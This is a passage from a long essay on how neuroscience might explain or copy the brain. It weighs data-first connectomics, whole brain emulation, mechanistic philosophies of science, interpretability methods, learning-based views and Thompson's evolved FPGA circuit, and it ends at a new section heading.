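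*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, a later essay in The Transmitter, extends the plan to molecules. Existing maps of the worm's wiring, genes and activity come from different animals, so they are hard to combine. The essay proposes that researchers stimulate and record every neuron in a living worm, then physically enlarge the same worm's tissue so that a microscope can map its synapses and molecules. They would repeat this with many worms and use the results to build a model of how a neuron's molecules determine its responses. They could test the model by deleting an ion channel from it and comparing the result with a worm edited to lack the same channel.

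The argument for this programme is that there are too many possible hypotheses for guessing to work well. Neuroscientists usually observe an effect, guess at its cause and test the guess. But the brain has hundreds of regions, thousands of cell types and perhaps millions of types of molecule, so almost all guesses are wrong, and each test reveals little about the rest of the system. In the function-first view, a guess about function narrows the search through the data. The Transmitter essay argues that the data should come first, because someone without data is unlikely to guess correctly.

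The essay's historical example is less convincing. Physicists worked out how electrons behave in semiconductors, which let engineers design microchips, and the essay expresses hope for a similar "microchip moment" in neuroscience. But those engineers were building something new and knew what they wanted it to do. Neuroscientists are in the position of someone who has a finished chip and wants to know what it computes, and knowledge of semiconductor physics is much less useful for that.

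### A new definition of understanding

In *From Pixels to Minds* (2026), Viren Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team, and the Harvard neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman make a different case for collecting data first. They point out that the drawings of Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the nineteenth-century brain anatomist, showed only the connections that fitted the pathway he wanted to illustrate. A connectome shows every connection. They call this lack of bias a blessing and a curse, because one pathway is much harder to pick out when all the others are shown too.

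The data are arriving fast. The first worm connectome took a decade, while eight more took two years in total. A cubic millimetre of human cortex has produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and a whole brain is about a million times larger. Jain and Lichtman doubt that anyone will reduce these data to a simple model that a person can follow, because evolution builds on accidents and leaves clumsy solutions in place. They suggest a new definition instead, under which researchers understand a circuit to the extent that they can simulate its activity, predict what happens when they silence a neuron or cut a connection, and generate artificial connectomes that look like real ones. They expect artificial intelligence to do much of this.

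The proposal makes success easier to judge, because anyone can check whether a prediction came true, whereas people may disagree for decades about whether an explanation is good. But it replaces the goal of explanation with prediction. A program that predicted every effect of a lesion would count as understanding even if no one could say why its predictions were correct. Krakauer and Marr wanted reasons, so they would probably not accept Jain and Lichtman's proposal as an answer to their question.

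Jain and Lichtman also say that wiring is not enough. A standard connectome does not show which receptors a synapse has, how strong it is, or how chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin change the behaviour of a whole circuit. They hope that machine learning can estimate the missing values from tissue in which researchers have mapped all the wiring and recorded some activity. So even in defending the connectome, they argue for collecting several kinds of data, and researchers have to decide which kinds.

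### Copying a brain without understanding it

A weaker claim is that component detail suffices to copy a system. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for scanning a brain and running it as software, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) hypothesize that this requires only a database of the relevant low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If rhythms shared by many neurons turn out to be essential for forming concepts, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce those rhythms even if its builders have never heard of them.

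The economist Robin Hanson argues for the same approach in *The Age of Em*. Researchers would find out how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs, map how the neurons connect, and then simulate the whole network on a computer. The 6502 emulation that runs old games works the same way.

Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation more strictly than a simulation. Let x(t) be the state of the original system at time t and I its input. The system changes by some rule D and produces an output by some rule R:

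x(t + 1) = D(I, x(t))

O(t) = R(x(t))

One system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the other only if it also follows the same internal rule, once each of its states is paired with one of the original's. A program that looks up sums in a table simulates an adder, while one that computes the value of every gate emulates it. A copy of a brain cannot meet this standard strictly, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and a tiny initial difference then grows until the copy and the original do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the copy's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, so the copy does something the original could equally well have done.

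Sandberg and Bostrom also assume "scale separation", meaning that events on a small scale affect a larger one only in ways that a simpler description can capture. A computer's logic operations are separate from its electric currents in this sense, but in a turbulent fluid, nobody can predict the large eddies accurately without simulating the small ones. This condition is the same as the earlier test of a valid coarse-graining. If the brain has no level that is separate from smaller scales in this way, they say, emulating it is not feasible.

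If there is such a level, its location matters a great deal. They distinguish eleven levels of detail, including these four, with estimates for running a human brain in real time:

| Level | What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spikes and the changing states of synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
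| 6 | Also concentrations of chemicals within each cell | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll, most of the experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap expected an emulation to need a level of detail between levels 4 and 6. Level 6 takes ten million times as much computing as level 4, so not knowing which level is right could mean using far more computing than necessary. More abstract models need less data and computing but more understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom think early emulations may have to include more detail than later ones because nobody will yet know what can safely be left out.

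They also qualify their hypothesis, writing that brain emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Researchers need theories to recognize which data are relevant, and some knowledge of how a brain behaves to test the copy. They claim only that a copy takes far less understanding than a full explanation would. The requirements have also changed since the 2008 roadmap, which called for the ability to scan a brain, interpret the scan and run the resulting model. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, which announces a successor to the roadmap, puts recording brain activity first, ahead of reconstructing the wiring and modelling it. Researchers apparently no longer expect to work out how neurons behave from a scan alone.

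Copying is a separate goal, and achieving it would not necessarily achieve the other three goals. The biologist Sophien Kamoun has similarly said that people can modify a smartphone, or a genome, without understanding it. Phones are easier to modify this way because their designers built them to accept new software. Byrnes imagines that a copy of a brain made without understanding it would mostly break if somebody changed parts of it at random.

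### Milk and nausea

Byrnes bases his doubts on biological cases in which researchers learned little about what mattered from individual cells. In one case, neurons in a mother's hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes while her baby suckles. Each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, and the pulse makes the breast eject milk.

Researchers took decades to build a model in which simulated neurons produced these bursts, even though the cells were unusually easy to reach and the researchers knew exactly what pattern they were trying to reproduce. The model that finally worked, in 2008, included several things that a standard account of neurons leaves out. Neurons normally receive signals on branches called dendrites, but these cells also release chemicals from their dendrites, both oxytocin and substances called endocannabinoids. The chemicals spread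 through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing a synapse. A connectome lists synapses, so a simulation built from one would lack this form of communication, and its builders might not know that anything was wrong.

Someone who knows the function can manage with much less detail. A programmer could quickly write the rule "Release a short pulse of oxytocin every few minutes during suckling", and Byrnes thinks it is adequate for most purposes. But it would not help someone who wanted to know how a drug affects the cells, because it leaves out the mechanism that the drug acts on.

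His other case is taste aversion. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food in future. It doesn't learn this if the nausea comes within seconds or minutes, or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found a likely explanation in the insular cortex, a region involved in taste. A new taste starts two chemical processes in neurons there, both after a delay of 15 to 30 minutes. One ends about three hours after the taste and the other after about eight. Byrnes presumes that a later nausea signal interacts with whichever process is still active.

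Suppose two rats feel sick at noon. One tried a new food at 7 a.m. and the other two days earlier. Their neurons might have the same wiring and voltages at noon, but only the first rat will learn to avoid the food. A coarse-graining that keeps wiring and voltages but discards chemistry puts both rats in the same state, so it fails for the same reason as a badly placed line between 0 and 1. A researcher who had tested such neurons only with stimuli a few seconds apart would probably attribute the difference to noise. Knowing that animals connect food with later sickness would give the researcher a reason to look for a chemical trace that lasts for hours.

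Byrnes worries that the slow chemical traces involved in acquiring a dislike of oysters may also affect abilities that people would care more about preserving in a copied brain. He thinks, for instance, that people recall an idea more easily if they were using it three hours ago than if they last thought about it yesterday, and that a copy might need this effect to do good scientific work.

### Counting the parts

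Copying the brain seems attractive partly because neurons look like standard components that the brain arranges into a huge variety of circuits. If they are, someone copying the brain would have to study only a small number of kinds of neuron and synapse, while someone trying to explain it would have to work out a much larger number of functional parts.

Byrnes suspects that N and M are about equal. There are many odd components, such as a type of junction in the thalamus where three neurons meet instead of two and one of them sends signals out through its dendrites. Jain and Lichtman report that even a fruit fly may have more than a thousand types of neuron. Many receptors also set off chains of chemical reactions that can change almost anything about a cell on almost any timescale, and a copier would have to work out these chains for every type of cell that has them. Byrnes thinks M is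 at most in the hundreds or low thousands. The human genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and they have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain's algorithm.

His limit on M is only a rough guess. Genes work in combination, so 20,000 of them could in principle specify far more than a few thousand parts. Even if N and M were equal, the two jobs might not be equally hard. Laboratories have routine methods for measuring how a type of neuron responds to a current, but none for discovering what a circuit is for. Still, the comparison weakens the assumption that copying must be easier because it deals with simpler things.

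### Why did the simulation fail?

Suppose a team has scanned a brain, built the model and switched it on, and the model does not behave like a brain. The team can check for bugs in the program, faults in the scan and errors in the biological measurements. But if the model lacks a mechanism that nobody thought to measure, those checks will find nothing wrong. Byrnes thinks a team without a functional account would be stuck at this point. A team that knew what gene expression contributes to some part of the brain could estimate what it would lose by leaving gene expression out, and might find a simpler substitute.

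Participants in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 online discussion that included Sandberg, shared this worry. One feared that researchers would endlessly adjust parameters, and that a very good fit could hide a bad model. Sandberg and Bostrom count a copy of an individual as successful when its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other brain. However, the scanning methods in the 2023 discussion destroy the brain, so nobody could run new tests on the original and compare its results with the copy's.

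Researchers can test parts of the process without a theory of the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest creating an artificial network with a known structure, generating fake scans of it and checking whether the reconstruction software recovers the network. Researchers could also grow an organoid, a small clump of human neural tissue, record its activity while it is alive, then slice and scan it and check whether a model based on the scan predicts the recordings. The first test can only show that the software recovers what people built into the network. The organoid is a better test because it contains real cells, including any undiscovered mechanisms. But organoids don't do anything in particular, so researchers could compare only patterns of activity and couldn't tell which differences would matter to a working brain.

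### The argument from fast reactions

The most direct reply to Byrnes is that the troublesome chemistry is too slow to matter. David Dalrymple (known as davidad), who has worked on copying the worm's nervous system, makes this argument in the 2023 discussion. People can react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so anything else involved in a fast reaction must be electrical. In living tissue, voltage differences exist only across membranes. Davidad concludes that all the processing behind thought depends on what happens at membranes and synapses, and that a copy can leave out most of the rest, including the networks of genes that regulate one another.

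Rough figures support the step about diffusion. A molecule takes about x²/2D to diffuse a distance x, where D is around 0.5 square micrometres per millisecond for a small molecule in water. Such a molecule crosses a synaptic gap of 20 nanometres in less than a thousandth of a millisecond, but takes around 10 seconds to diffuse 100 micrometres, about the length of a short dendrite.

The argument works for snap judgements, but taste aversion is not a snap judgement. Several readers of the discussion objected that much of what people value in thinking takes longer than a few seconds and may involve lasting changes in the brain. One pointed out that *C. elegans* can take several hours to reset its preferred temperature by making new proteins inside a neuron. davidad replied that a copy made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, and he was unsure how much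 less useful this would make it. The readers discussed a mathematics prodigy whose brain is copied on the way into an exam. The copy might well pass, since the prodigy had already learned the material through months of practice, but it could not then spend months learning a new field.

A slow process can also affect a fast one by setting the conditions under which it runs. The number of receptors at a synapse might take hours to change, yet it helps determine how strongly the next cell reacts within milliseconds. A copier can treat that number as fixed for a short simulation but still has to know what it is. Accordingly, davidad thinks that a scan would have to show the densities of dozens of kinds of membrane protein as well as the shapes and connections of neurons. He gives a probability of about 70% that this will be a serious obstacle, and about 30% that glia, the non-neuronal cells that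 help regulate synapses, will be one.

His cost estimates show how much money knowing what to measure could save. To see the proteins, technicians would have to expand the brain's tissue to 11 times its size in each direction, to a volume of about 1.9 cubic metres. A single light microscope would need about 190 trillion seconds to image it, so finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. If a cell's shape and the sizes of its synapses reliably indicate which proteins it has, faster X-ray machines could image the brain instead for about $3 billion. Researchers would first have to test this by measuring the proteins in samples from every brain area.

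### Training a network to behave like the brain

Supporters of a more radical reply accept that simulating every neuron is too hard. They would instead collect a great deal of data on an animal's inputs and outputs, then train an artificial neural network to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. For a mouse, they would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, build a digital version of the laboratory and the mouse's body, and train the network until the digital mouse behaved like the real one. They could later train another network to predict the first one's weights from brain scans, so that a scan could help personalize the copy. Knowledge of neuroscience would help them choose a suitable type of network but would not be strictly necessary.

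This removes the need to model the strange components Byrnes lists, but the result is not an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, the project lead for the 2025 report, says that large language models are in a sense brain simulators, whereas an emulation has to replicate the architecture that gave rise to the behaviour.

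The distinction matters most in situations that the training data don't cover. In the 2023 discussion, participants considered training a network on recordings of neural activity instead of behaviour, which would give it more information about the underlying processes. They still thought it could easily go wrong in unfamiliar conditions, because many internal processes can fit the same recordings. Researchers who had measured the physical causes of the brain's activity could work out what it would do in a new situation, but with only a trained network they would have to hope that the old pattern continued. A network trained to imitate a mouse would also be as hard to explain as the real animal, although researchers could read every number inside it.

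## Views that reject the choice between function and parts

Researchers who want to begin by studying function and those who want to begin by measuring the parts both assume that one task can be done before the other. Some philosophers of science think the two have to be done together. Other critics look for a system's principles in how it learned and expect to find few in the finished circuit. A few doubt that every system has a simple level of description between its physics and its behaviour.

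### Revising the function along with the parts

The philosopher Patricia Churchland and the computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski criticized Marr's claim that his three levels are largely independent. They accepted that one algorithm can run on many kinds of hardware, but this does not show which algorithm a brain uses. Many algorithms can solve the same problem, and facts about neurons rule some out. For instance, a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so someone who recognizes a face in half a second has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. They also objected that the brain has many levels of organization, from molecules and synapses up to whole systems, and that what counts as function at one level is implementation at the next. In a chip, likewise, an inverter is part of an adder but also has a function and parts of its own.

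William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, and later Carl Craver, built a philosophy of science on similar observations. They think biologists explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, meaning the parts whose organized activities together produce it. According to Bechtel and Richardson, researchers usually begin by splitting a task into simpler ones and assigning each to a part. The first assignment is generally too simple, and researchers learn from its failures how to correct both their list of parts and their description of the task.

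In a famous example from memory research, a finding about a part of the brain changed researchers' account of its function. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he still got better with practice at drawing a shape he could see only in a mirror, even though he did not remember practising. Researchers who had thought of memory as one ability now had a reason to divide it into at least two.

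Craver also proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change the system's behavior, and triggering that behavior should change what the part does. Brown's story about the computer and the heat camera shows why both directions matter. Opening a file warms the processor, but gently warming the processor does not open a file, so the heat is not part of how the computer opens files.

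Bechtel and Richardson's account would be wrong about neuroscience if researchers regularly specified a function at the start and never had to change it after examining the parts, or if a complete list of parts regularly led to an account of function without any earlier guess. A single counterexample would not be enough, because they describe what usually happens. Their view is also rather hard to refute because almost any real investigation includes some movement between function and parts. A researcher deciding how to spend next year's budget needs more specific advice.

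### Five steps from a finding to a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, offer more specific advice to people who study artificial networks, much of it drawn from mistakes that neuroscientists have made. They first warn that every finding depends partly on how it was measured. In activation patching, for example, researchers replace an activation in one run of a network with one from another run and check whether the output changes. The result can vary with how they altered the input and how they scored the output.

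Hu and colleagues' first principle is to treat the choice of what to explain as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a neuron that responds selectively to one thing tend to assume that it is the right unit to study. But in the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read the details of a task from the population's activity after excluding the individually selective neurons. In artificial networks, too, a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. Other researchers have changed a network's behaviour by manipulating single units with recognizable meanings, so the single unit is sometimes the right choice. Hu and colleagues recommend checking the neighbouring levels, for example by testing whether the population carries the same information without the selective unit.

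The next principle is that a system may contain information it does not use. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorize the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. To show that a system uses the information, an investigator normally has to remove or change it and see whether later stages change as expected.

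A successful intervention shows that a part matters but not what it does, which is the subject of the third principle. When researchers briefly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song deteriorates for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so it exaggerated the region's contribution to singing. Interventions on artificial networks can produce the opposite error. After researchers remove some components of a language model, later components partly compensate, which makes the missing ones look less important than they were. Hu and colleagues therefore want investigators to state what operation they think a part performs, and then predict which quantities an intervention should change and which it should not.

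The fourth principle concerns how the parts depend on one another, which researchers have tested in mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its premotor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might hold a copy, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. The results fit two partly redundant modules, each able to maintain the activity and restore it in the other. If the researchers had silenced only one side, they could have concluded that the region hardly mattered.

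Finally, the investigator checks what stays the same when the system changes, and may have to start again by choosing something else to explain. In language models, some algorithms persist across training and model sizes, although different components carry them out. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into simpler features, find different individual features when retrained from a new random start. The features still tend to occupy the same subspaces, or sets of directions in the network's activity, so a researcher who wanted a stable explanation would do better to describe the subspace than any one feature.

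These principles partly support both sides of the earlier dispute. An investigator has to say precisely what behaviour needs explaining and guess what a part does, as the function-first researchers want, but the measurements can show that the guess was about the wrong kind of object. However, Hu and colleagues argue mainly from cases in which someone drew a conclusion too early. They do not compare teams that followed the principles with teams that didn't, so nobody knows how much the extra work would help. If the first object a team chose almost always passed the later checks, most of that work would be wasted. The search for something stable would never end if networks that behaved alike shared no structure at any level.

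### Finding the principles in the training

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, accept that a complex system can have compact principles but doubt that researchers will find them in the finished circuit. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. After training, the network has millions of weights. Students can understand the code, but Lillicrap and Kording did not feel that they grasped how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, and they knew no one who did.

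The code has three main ingredients. The architecture says how the units connect and therefore how an input x and the weights w produce an output. The objective is a number L that measures how bad the outputs are on a set of examples. The learning rule says how to change the weights to reduce L. The simplest version is

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is how fast L rises as a weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. The program applies this line to every weight, over and over.

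A network with one weight shows what the rule explains and what it leaves out. Suppose the network's output is w times its input, L is half the squared error on one example, w starts at 0 and η is 0.1. One example pairs the input 1 with the output 3, and the other pairs 2 with 6. The first example moves w to 0.3, the second moves it to 1.38, and further passes through both bring it close to 3. If the outputs had been 5 and 10, the same code would have brought w close to 5. The code explains why w settles where it does, but the number 3 came from the data. A large network has millions of such numbers, and they affect one another.

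Lillicrap and Kording think those numbers cannot be summarized briefly, and they use games to explain why. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for judging positions in Go. Even if players consider only 100 moves at each of 800 turns, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games, and a discovery that ruled out half of them would leave about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. Object recognition is hard to summarize because the world is full of arbitrary facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies these facts. As of 2019, researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and a person could not have followed even the compressed versions.

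Neuroscientists who hope for a simpler description of the brain often compare it with a gas, whose temperature and pressure predict a great deal even though nobody can track every atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique, with a memory that in effect goes back to the animal's birth. Averaging over neurons could therefore discard what the animal has learned.

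The argument from compression does not fully establish its conclusion. A telephone directory is also full of arbitrary facts that nobody could reduce to a few rules, but one sentence can explain how to look up a number. A trained network might similarly store a vast amount of knowledge and use it in a way that can be described briefly. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this when they express the hope that researchers may come to understand how a brain turns its data into computation. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of image-recognition networks as models of sight, is more optimistic about the finished network. Only certain sets of weights work well, so those sets may share properties that would allow a shorter description. The review also notes that the short recipe depends on training data that are undeniably not compact.

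The recipe lets engineers build another network, improve it or train it for a different task, and Lillicrap and Kording reasonably consider this more useful than having one set of weights. But the recipe does not explain why a particular network mistook a particular cat for a dog. To correct only that mistake, an engineer would have to look inside the network or collect more examples.

Lillicrap and Kording say they would change their minds if an "intermediate language" let programmers write a strong Go player or image recognizer directly, without training. Researchers have since taken a step in this direction by recovering the algorithms of some small trained networks, but those networks do much narrower tasks. The recipe would also be a poor guide if networks with the same architecture, objective, learning rule and data often ended up using different algorithms, because it would explain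 why they all perform well but not how any one of them does it.

### Learning and instinct in the brain

Lillicrap and Kording recommended that neuroscientists study the brain through its objectives, learning rules and architecture, and they made the same case that year in a paper with Blake Richards and other colleagues. One reason is that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. Human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, while a brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, or more than 16,000 per bit. The genome therefore has to contain rules for growing and adjusting the connections, and these rules must be much shorter than a description of the adult brain.

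Steven Byrnes takes the idea further in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with broad abilities like a person's). He expects neurons often do useful things in hopelessly complicated ways, because evolution can use any of their side effects. Still, if a circuit does something useful, he thinks people can find out what it does and why this helps, then write ordinary code that does the same. He is most confident about the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the human brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform machine for learning to predict and act. Investigators can therefore look for how its neurons improve its predictions or choices, since whatever they do should improve one or the other.

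Byrnes is less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks hold many inborn reactions. Evolution could have kept an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in another 499, but there would be no neat reason for its exact form. Byrnes concludes that the operating principles of human intelligence may be much easier to understand than those of the nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons. A reader fairly objected that "operating principles" changes meaning within this comparison, from the algorithms behind human intelligence to every physical cause in the worm. Byrnes explains in an added note that he is comparing how a brain produces a known set of abilities with everything that a nervous system does to help an animal survive and reproduce. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether a worm's crawling, which is also a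 known ability, would be hard to explain.

Recent surveys of brain cells are partly consistent with this view. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review article that had not yet been peer-reviewed, starts from atlases that sort the cells of the whole mouse brain by which genes are active in them. The atlases show the greatest variety of cell types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, which have far fewer neurons than the cortex. Different areas of the cortex mostly share the same types. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially varied, and one had estimated that it might contain 1,000 types of cell.

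Chen and Macosko explain this by dividing the brain into two systems. A "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, grows by adding copies of similar units, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network without rewriting its code. A "steering subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specialized circuits for inborn drives and reflexes, and grows mainly by adding new cell types. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles in the head to contract in the right order and in coordination with breathing, so that food does not enter the airway. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to the part of a company's software that handles tax rules, where programmers must write out each case separately.

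If they are right, advice about where to look for principles should vary with the part of the brain. A researcher might find one learning rule that explains a great deal about the cortex, but there may be hundreds of small functions in the brainstem to work out individually. The neurons that release oxytocin in bursts, Byrnes's earlier example of a circuit that took decades to model, are in the hypothalamus, so they may not be typical of the whole brain.

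The atlases do not show that the cortex runs a simple algorithm. A small set of cell types can form complicated circuits, just as one type of transistor can form any digital chip, and two neurons with the same active genes may have learned to do different things. The division would be harder to defend if later atlases showed that areas for vision and language each needed their own large set of cell types, or if the wiring of the cortex differed between areas in ways that experience could not explain. The more general claim about learning would also be harder to defend if the important abilities of the cortex appeared fully formed in animals without the relevant experience.

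### A circuit that does not use its bits

All these proposals assume that some simple description exists, either of the finished system or of how it came about. Adrian Thompson's experiment with an electronic circuit is the best-known reason to doubt this. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a ten-by-ten square of cells on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose connections and logic functions an engineer can change by loading new settings. Each cell could exchange signals with its immediate neighbours and perform a simple logical operation.

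The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, keeping its output at 5 V for one and 0 V for the other. An engineer with a clock could easily do this by timing each cycle, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell passes on a signal within about five nanoseconds, while a cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, 200,000 times as long. Many people told him it could not work.

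A computer evolved the circuit without a human designer. A string of 1,800 bits specified the settings of the 100 cells, which allows about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits. The computer started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the real chip, played five bursts of each tone and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the tones. It then copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and filled the other 49 places by combining successful strings and flipping a few bits at random.

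The best of the original 50 circuits put out 5 V whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit more or less copied its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared about 600 generations later. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every path that led to the output and found that only about half the cells and wires could affect it. Next, a program picked cells at random, held their outputs at 0 or 1, and kept each change if the circuit still worked. This left a circuit that used only 32 cells. Some cells had no connected path to the output, but he could not hold them constant without harming performance. Holding the logical output of one of these cells constant made the circuit much worse. He suspected that they affected their neighbours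 through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature and to its position on the chip. It worked over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C. When he loaded the best circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

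Later tests showed where the description in bits fails. While the input is high, the gates settle at fixed values of 0 or 1 within tens of nanoseconds and stay there. The input stays high for 500 microseconds with the lower tone and 50 microseconds with the higher one, and the circuit reacts differently to the two tones within 200 nanoseconds after the input falls. Two states with the same bits can therefore lead to different outputs, so no rule about the bits alone can describe the circuit. Something else in the chip must record how long the input was high. The engineers suspected that charge was slowly building up in some unintended place, but they could not confirm it, and neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

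The same tests make the circuit look less mysterious than many retellings suggest. Treating the gates as ordinary logic explained why the loops settled while the input was high. The engineers also worked out how most of the circuit turned small differences in timing into a steady output, and found that the unconnected cells lay next to signals whose delays were critical. They showed that the circuit was unlikely to drift into strange behaviour after long use, because every cycle of the input reset it. They would have failed if they had analysed the circuit only in terms of bits, but they explained most of it by also considering voltages where bits didn't work.

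Thompson's explanation for the strange design is that human engineers cannot keep track of every physical interaction in a circuit, so they divide it into parts, restrict how the parts affect one another, and build larger parts from those. An evolutionary search does not need these restrictions because it only tests whether the whole circuit works.

### Does the brain have a clean level?

The physicist Richard Jones makes the same point about brains in *Your mind will not be uploaded*. Engineers can simulate the processor in a phone without simulating its atoms because they designed the circuit elements to have clear thresholds. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect a similar "digital abstraction layer" there. The brain's signals also keep changing its physical structure, for example by strengthening or weakening synapses.

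Jones thinks the basic unit of information processing in living things is the molecule. A protein can act as a logic gate if it speeds up a chemical reaction only when certain other chemicals have attached to it. Single cells were using such molecules to respond to their surroundings long before neurons existed. Neurons added fast electrical signals, but these still depend on proteins that change shape. Jones concludes that a true simulation of a brain would have to work at the scale of molecules, which no foreseeable computer could manage. He adds, much more tentatively, that randomness in the brain may ultimately come from quantum physics and might make an exact copy impossible in principle.

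Hanson had already answered a similar argument from the writer Tim Lee, who compared the brain to the weather. Lee argued that any simulation of a natural system leaves something out, and that the small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Hanson replies in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that evolution selected brains to process signals, while nothing selected the weather to do so. He argues that a system that must produce particular outputs from particular inputs has to keep the rest of its physics from interfering, so someone copying a brain needs to reproduce only the signals and how each part transforms them. As evidence, he cites the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, and people's ability to do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug.

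A little arithmetic shows what Lee and Hanson disagree about. Suppose a simplified model makes a new error e at each step, and the system multiplies any existing error by a. After n steps the total error is

e(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new error e. If e is 0.01 and a is 0.5, the total error never exceeds 0.02. If a is 1.1, it reaches about 1,378 after 100 steps. Digital chips keep a below 1 for small errors by restoring every signal to a clear 0 or 1. In weather, a is above 1. Hanson thinks that evolution must have kept a low in brains wherever it matters, but Lee sees no reason to believe this.

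Hanson's *Reply to Jones on Ems* ("ems" is his name for emulated brains) adds that evolution does produce modular designs. Bodies have separate organs, one main type of blood system and one main type of muscle for many different purposes. Jones's argument about molecules would apply to a bone or a lung as much as to a brain, yet engineers have replaced some organs without copying their molecules. Hanson also says that randomness is easy to simulate and that FPGAs allow signals to change the hardware. However, Thompson's chip was an FPGA, and his circuit used physical effects that a description of its programmed logic leaves out.

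Artificial ears are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. An ear turns sound into nerve signals, so engineers knew what the device had to do, and the patient's brain can learn to interpret an imperfect signal. Engineers would have no such clear specification for replacing a piece of cortex, and the rest of the brain might depend on details nobody had noticed. The effects of drugs and blows show that brains tolerate some disturbances, but not that they tolerate the particular omissions in a model.

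Thompson's circuit is also weaker evidence for Jones than it seems. It evolved in one corner of one chip, so a circuit could rely on that corner's quirks without penalty. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, in the hope of evolving one that would work on any of them. Inherited brain circuits are tested more like this, because genes have to build a working brain in every new body, and no two bodies are the same. This limits how far inherited circuits can depend on accidents of the material, but learning takes place in one particular brain and could use any peculiarity that lasts.

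The two men also set different standards. Jones asks for a simulation that would convince an outside observer that it had captured a particular person. Hanson wants a machine that can do most people's jobs, and says that the equivalent of a person on mild drugs would be enough. A simplified model could easily meet Hanson's standard but fail Jones's.

Researchers could help settle the remaining disagreement by replacing some neurons in a living animal with a device that reproduced only their electrical signals and responses, then watching the animal for long enough to include learning. If it behaved and learned normally, and the same thing happened in many parts of the brain, Jones would be wrong about the need for molecules. If models with accurate wiring and electrical responses kept failing until their builders added more and more chemistry, Hanson's confidence in separate signals would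 look misplaced. Taste aversion already gives Jones one case, because the animal's neurons seem to keep a chemical record of a meal for hours. But a model may need only two numbers from that record, one for which taste it was and one for roughly how long ago the animal tasted it.

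## Whether full data on a known chip reveal how it works

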